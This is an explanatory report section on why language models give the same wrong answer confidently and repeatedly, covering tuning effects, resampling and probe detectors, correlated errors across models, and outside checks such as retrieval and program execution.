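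Training can concentrate a model's answers too. A base model has only learned to predict text, and developers then tune it on example replies and often on pairs of replies in which one is preferred. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models of 7 to 15 billion parameters with their tuned versions on 22,267 factual questions. High-confidence errors, defined as wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95, made up 0.2% to 0.5% of the base models' answers and 2.5% to 9.3% of the tuned models' answers. When the researchers sampled ten more replies to each of the questions that produced these errors, 68.4% of the tuned models' high-confidence errors came back identical. The AUROC of answer entropy was 0.78 for base models and 0.51 for tuned ones.

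Tuning also produced many more correct high-confidence answers. The next table shows this for a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose developers published every stage of training. The last column comes from dividing the published shares.

| Stage | High-confidence and right | High-confidence and wrong | Wrong, of all high-confidence answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| Tuned on example replies | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
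| Then on preferred replies | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| Then on tasks with checkable answers | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

The number of high-confidence errors grew almost fourteenfold, but the chance that a high-confidence answer is wrong grew about threefold.

Huang and colleagues trace part of the effect to the training formula for preferred replies, called direct preference optimisation:

L = −ln σ(βΔ)

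Here Δ measures how much more strongly the tuned model favours the preferred reply than the original model did, β is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The slope of L with respect to Δ is −β·σ(−βΔ), which is never zero. Training therefore always rewards a larger Δ, even when the model has no information about the fact.

To test this, they capped the gap. After eight passes through the training data, a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters made 1,559 high-confidence errors with the cap and 2,409 without it. After a single pass, the numbers were 1,591 and 1,630, so the missing cap explains few of the errors when training is short. The paper's tables are also inconsistent about accuracy. In one, tuning lowers Mistral's accuracy from 52.3% to 41.6%, and in another, accuracy rises on both sets of questions. The study supports the claim that tuning concentrates answers,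 but it doesn't establish whether the answers are more often correct.

The remaining explanation, that models learn misconceptions from text, is the most familiar and has the least direct evidence. Tan and colleagues suggest that consistent errors may come from common misconceptions in the training data or from biases introduced by tuning, and they call for controlled experiments to find out. Errors that several models share fit the misconception explanation, but they would also appear if developers tuned their models in similar ways or if the test were flawed.

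### Fifteen samples with the same wrong answer

Tan and colleagues defined consistent errors by resampling alone. They took a model's greedy answer to each question and 15 more samples at a temperature of 0.5, then used an entailment model to test whether the replies implied one another. A wrong answer counted as consistent only if all 16 replies meant the same thing. The questions came from SciQ (science) and TriviaQA (trivia).

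Across nine sizes of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, the number of inconsistent errors fell sharply as the models grew, while the number of consistent ones stayed level or rose slightly. Suppose a small model gets 40 of 100 answers wrong, 10 of them consistently, and a larger one gets 20 wrong, also 10 of them consistently. Resampling can expose three-quarters of the small model's errors but only half of the larger model's.

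The researchers then tested four kinds of detector on four models. For each model they built two test sets with the same number of wrong answers, all consistent in one set and all inconsistent in the other. Three detectors were average token probability, the probability the model assigns to its answer being true, and the entropy of ten samples. The fourth was a probe, a small classifier trained on labelled answers to recognise errors from the model's hidden states, which are the numbers the model computes internally while processing text. The table gives the AUROCs for Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ.

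| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| Probability that the answer is true | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Entropy of ten samples | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| Probe trained on SciQ | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Probe trained on TriviaQA | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| SciQ probe plus a second model | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA probe plus a second model | 0.89 | 0.82 |

Across all models and both question sets, entropy's AUROC on consistent errors was between 0.36 and 0.54. The other detectors' declines are more informative because those detectors don't measure agreement. The probe declined least, but it requires labelled answers and access to the model's hidden states, which companies rarely provide for closed models.

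To improve the probe, Tan and colleagues gave the question and the first model's answer to a second model, trained another probe on the second model's hidden states, and took a weighted average of the two probes' scores. This raised the AUROC on consistent errors by 0.01 to 0.08. When the probes had been trained on the other question set, the gain was 0.05 to 0.10.

They also compared several second models for Qwen2.5-7B, whose own probe scored 0.825 on consistent errors. Adding a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family raised the score to 0.836, and adding one of that size from the Llama family raised it to 0.845. With models of about 70 billion parameters from the same two families, the scores were 0.869 and 0.879. Using the larger model therefore raised the score about three times as much as switching families. With the largest Qwen model, the best weighting gave no weight to Qwen2.5-7B's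 hidden states. Part of the gain may come from the larger model knowing more, in which case a tester could ask it the question instead.

### Agreement among 265,000 samples

Ding tested whether consistent errors recur when different people run the same model. The 53 members of a graduate course each wrote their own prompts, and together they drew 265,000 samples. The 394 questions came from GPQA and from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Each person compared two set-ups: GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4.1 mini, mini with and without step-by-step reasoning, or mini and the full GPT-4.1. On average, 2.5 people ran each question in each set-up.

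Higher agreement went with more correct answers in all twelve combinations of set-up and benchmark, but the rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59. The correlation was lowest for the full GPT-4.1 on GPQA, where 48% of the answers with at least 80% agreement were wrong (95% confidence interval 40% to 56%).

GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong on 28% of the GPQA questions for every person who ran them, and on 50% for at least one person. Confidently wrong means that at least 80% of the samples agreed and at most 30% were right. Often only two or three people ran a question, so the 28% would probably be somewhat lower with more runs. For GPT-4.1 mini with step-by-step reasoning, the figure was 8%.

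Ding's records don't show which version of each model people used, so he repeated part of the study with fixed versions on 48 questions. The full model agreed with itself more than the mini model did (0.89 against 0.82), but each was right 48% of the time.

*Confidently Wrong* reports a similar contrast between two small models on financial questions.

| | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| All answers that are right | 70% | 60% |
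| Answers unanimous in eight samples | 82% | 36% |
| Wrong answers that are unanimous | 63% | 13% |
| Unanimous answers that are right | 77% | 86% |

The last two rows follow from the shares published in *Confidently Wrong* (2026). Qwen is more accurate overall, but a unanimous answer from Llama is more likely to be right.

Ding also tested how much of the agreement on GPQA came from option positions. He used 48 questions, 12 for each correct letter, and drew 50 samples per question with the options in their original order and in two random orders. GPT-4.1 mini gave the same answer in all three orders on 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 did on 56%. Both models chose option D only about 15% of the time, regardless of its text, compared with 25% for an even spread.

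Mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29% after shuffling, and the full model's fell from 46% to 39%. A tendency to avoid D can't easily explain this, because the correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters both before and after the shuffle. The samples are small, so the drop may be partly due to chance. The models may also have seen some of the questions during training with the options in their original order.

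On 50 GPQA questions, agreement among GPT-4.1 mini's sampled answers had a rank correlation of 0.31 with correctness, compared with 0.21 for the model's stated confidence and 0.19 for the probability it assigned to its answer being true. These differences are well within the margin of error, and the program could read a stated confidence for only 39 of the questions. Averaging the three rankings didn't improve the correlation (0.30) but cut the calibration error from 0.30 to 0.13.

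Agreement was more useful for saving computation. A rule that stopped sampling once the answers agreed used 19.8 samples per question instead of 50, with the same error rate. Sending the smaller models' low-agreement questions to the full GPT-4.1 did not help. That approach reached at most 36% accuracy on GPQA, while using GPT-4.1 mini for every question reached 40%.

Ding's small follow-up covered Opus 4.7 and two other Claude models. The table also shows how often each model gave the same wrong answer as GPT-4.1, based on 46 of the 48 questions.

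| Model | Wrong when at least 80% of samples agree | Questions that both it and GPT-4.1 got wrong | Same wrong answer | Same wrong answer expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43% | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20% | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

Ding estimated the level expected by chance by shuffling the wrong answers among the questions, which preserves each model's preference for certain letters. The excess over this level was statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus. On six of the 46 questions, all four models were marked wrong. On one of these, all four answered D but the key lists B, so the key may be wrong.

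### Whether two models make the same mistakes

Tan and colleagues found that only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's consistent errors were also consistent errors of Llama 3.1 70B. Other studies report far more overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed two public leaderboards of older models. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on the other, compared with 33% and 13% for random choices. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

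These figures can all be true because they measure different things. Tan and colleagues count all of the first model's consistent errors, including errors on questions the second model answers correctly, and require the second model to repeat the error in every sample. The other studies count only questions that both models get wrong. Their questions also have a few fixed options, whereas free-text answers can be wrong in many more ways.

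Suppose model A makes 100 consistent errors. Model B answers 60 of those questions correctly and 40 wrongly. B gives the same wrong answer as A on 24 of the 40, and does so in every sample on 10 of those 24. One researcher could report that the two models agree on 60% of their joint errors, while another could report that B repeats 10% of A's consistent errors in every sample.

When B checks A's answers, the tester also needs *w*, the rate at which A's wrong answers pass. If B gives its usual answers, all 24 shared wrong answers pass, so *w* is 24%. If B also agrees with 80% of A's right answers, a pass multiplies the odds that A is right by 0.80/0.24, or 3.3. In Ding's data, GPT-4.1 was wrong on about 24 of the 46 questions. Opus gave the same wrong answer on 6 of them and Haiku on 10, so *w* is roughly 25% with Opus as the checker and roughly 42% with Haiku.

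What counts as chance also needs care. If nine in ten wrong answers to a question go to one tempting option, two unrelated models that both miss it will usually agree. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, therefore set the baseline separately for each question, using the wrong answers of all the other models. They tested 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks. Their measure starts from the cases in which at least one of two models is wrong, and takes the share in which both give the same wrong answer. They compare it with

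expected share = h · p₁p₂ / (p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂)

κ = (observed share − expected share) / (1 − expected share)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates and h is the chance that two wrong answers from other models match. If both models are wrong 40% of the time and h is 0.5, the expected share is 0.5 × 0.16/0.64, or 12.5%. An observed share of 25% gives a κ of 0.14, which is about the average they found. Models therefore share errors beyond what tempting options explain, though by less than the raw agreement rates suggest. For a tester the raw rate still matters, because a shared error passes whatever its cause.

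Checking an answer with a model from a different company may not catch shared mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured how strongly errors correlate between models that judge which of two replies is better. The correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different providers, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models, but only 0.07 between a leading model and one with openly available weights. With an average correlation of 0.44, six leading models provide about as much information as 1.9 independent ones (6 / (1 + 5 × 0.44)). Using an open model as a second opinion would let fewer shared mistakes through, but it would also reject more right answers because the open models made more errors of their own.

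Tieman and Markou tried to predict which pairs of models fail together. They compressed the models' replies to open-ended prompts and measured how much structure two models' replies shared, beyond what came from the characters they used. The average κ was 0.17 for the most similar pairs and 0.09 for the least similar. They have not tested whether choosing dissimilar models improves a joint answer.

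### Help from outside the model

Remedies that use only the model do little against consistent errors. Huang and colleagues tested five on a tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, including repeated sampling, a prompt that encouraged caution and a request to review the answer. None removed more than 8.3% of the high-confidence errors, and the caution prompt also removed 35% of the model's correct answers.

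Comparing answers from different models works better for flagging errors than for choosing an answer by vote. On the Colombian law questions, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Voting can't recover a right answer that only a few models give, but disagreement among the models can still mark the question for review. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measured how improbable the words of one model's answer were to a second model. On MMLU, this predicted errors better than the first model's own entropy for 12 of 15 pairs of models.

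A retrieved document can contradict a wrong answer that the model would never detect by itself, but the model may not use the document. In the medical study by Wang, Wang and Yang, roughly three-quarters or more of the unanimous wrong answers persisted despite documents that argued against them. When the source states the answer outright, a program can copy it from the source record instead of asking the model to endorse it, as in the verification step of *Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus* (2026).

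Running a program can settle whether 3691 is prime, because the result doesn't depend on what the model believes. But a correct result doesn't show that the program answers the user's question. With a calculator, all four models in *LLMs as a Jury* would still have wrongly reported the energy per mole, since their arithmetic was already correct. The tester has to check separately that the program uses the right inputs, method and units.

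**Facts the model knows independently.** The question about Australian winters relies on a fact the model learned separately from its mistake, so it needs no outside source. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) gives an idea of how often such facts are available. It asked models to choose between two candidates and tested separately whether they knew the relevant fact about each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 699 errors at its low reasoning setting, and in 424 of them (61%) it had both facts right when asked separately. At its high setting, it made 182 errors on the same number of questions and had both facts right in 66 of them (36%). Separate questions could therefore expose many errors, but a smaller share of those that remain after the model has reasoned for longer.

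Finding these questions takes some thought because the obvious follow-ups tend to repeat the original belief. A tester can ask what else would have to be true if the answer were right, then pick a consequence that people write about for unrelated reasons, as travel guides do with the seasons. To see whether the new questions help, the tester can collect 30 wrong answers that passed the negation, rewording and sub-question checks and count how many the new questions expose. The tester should also try this on 30 right answers, since a conflict may mean that the model is wrong about the separate fact.
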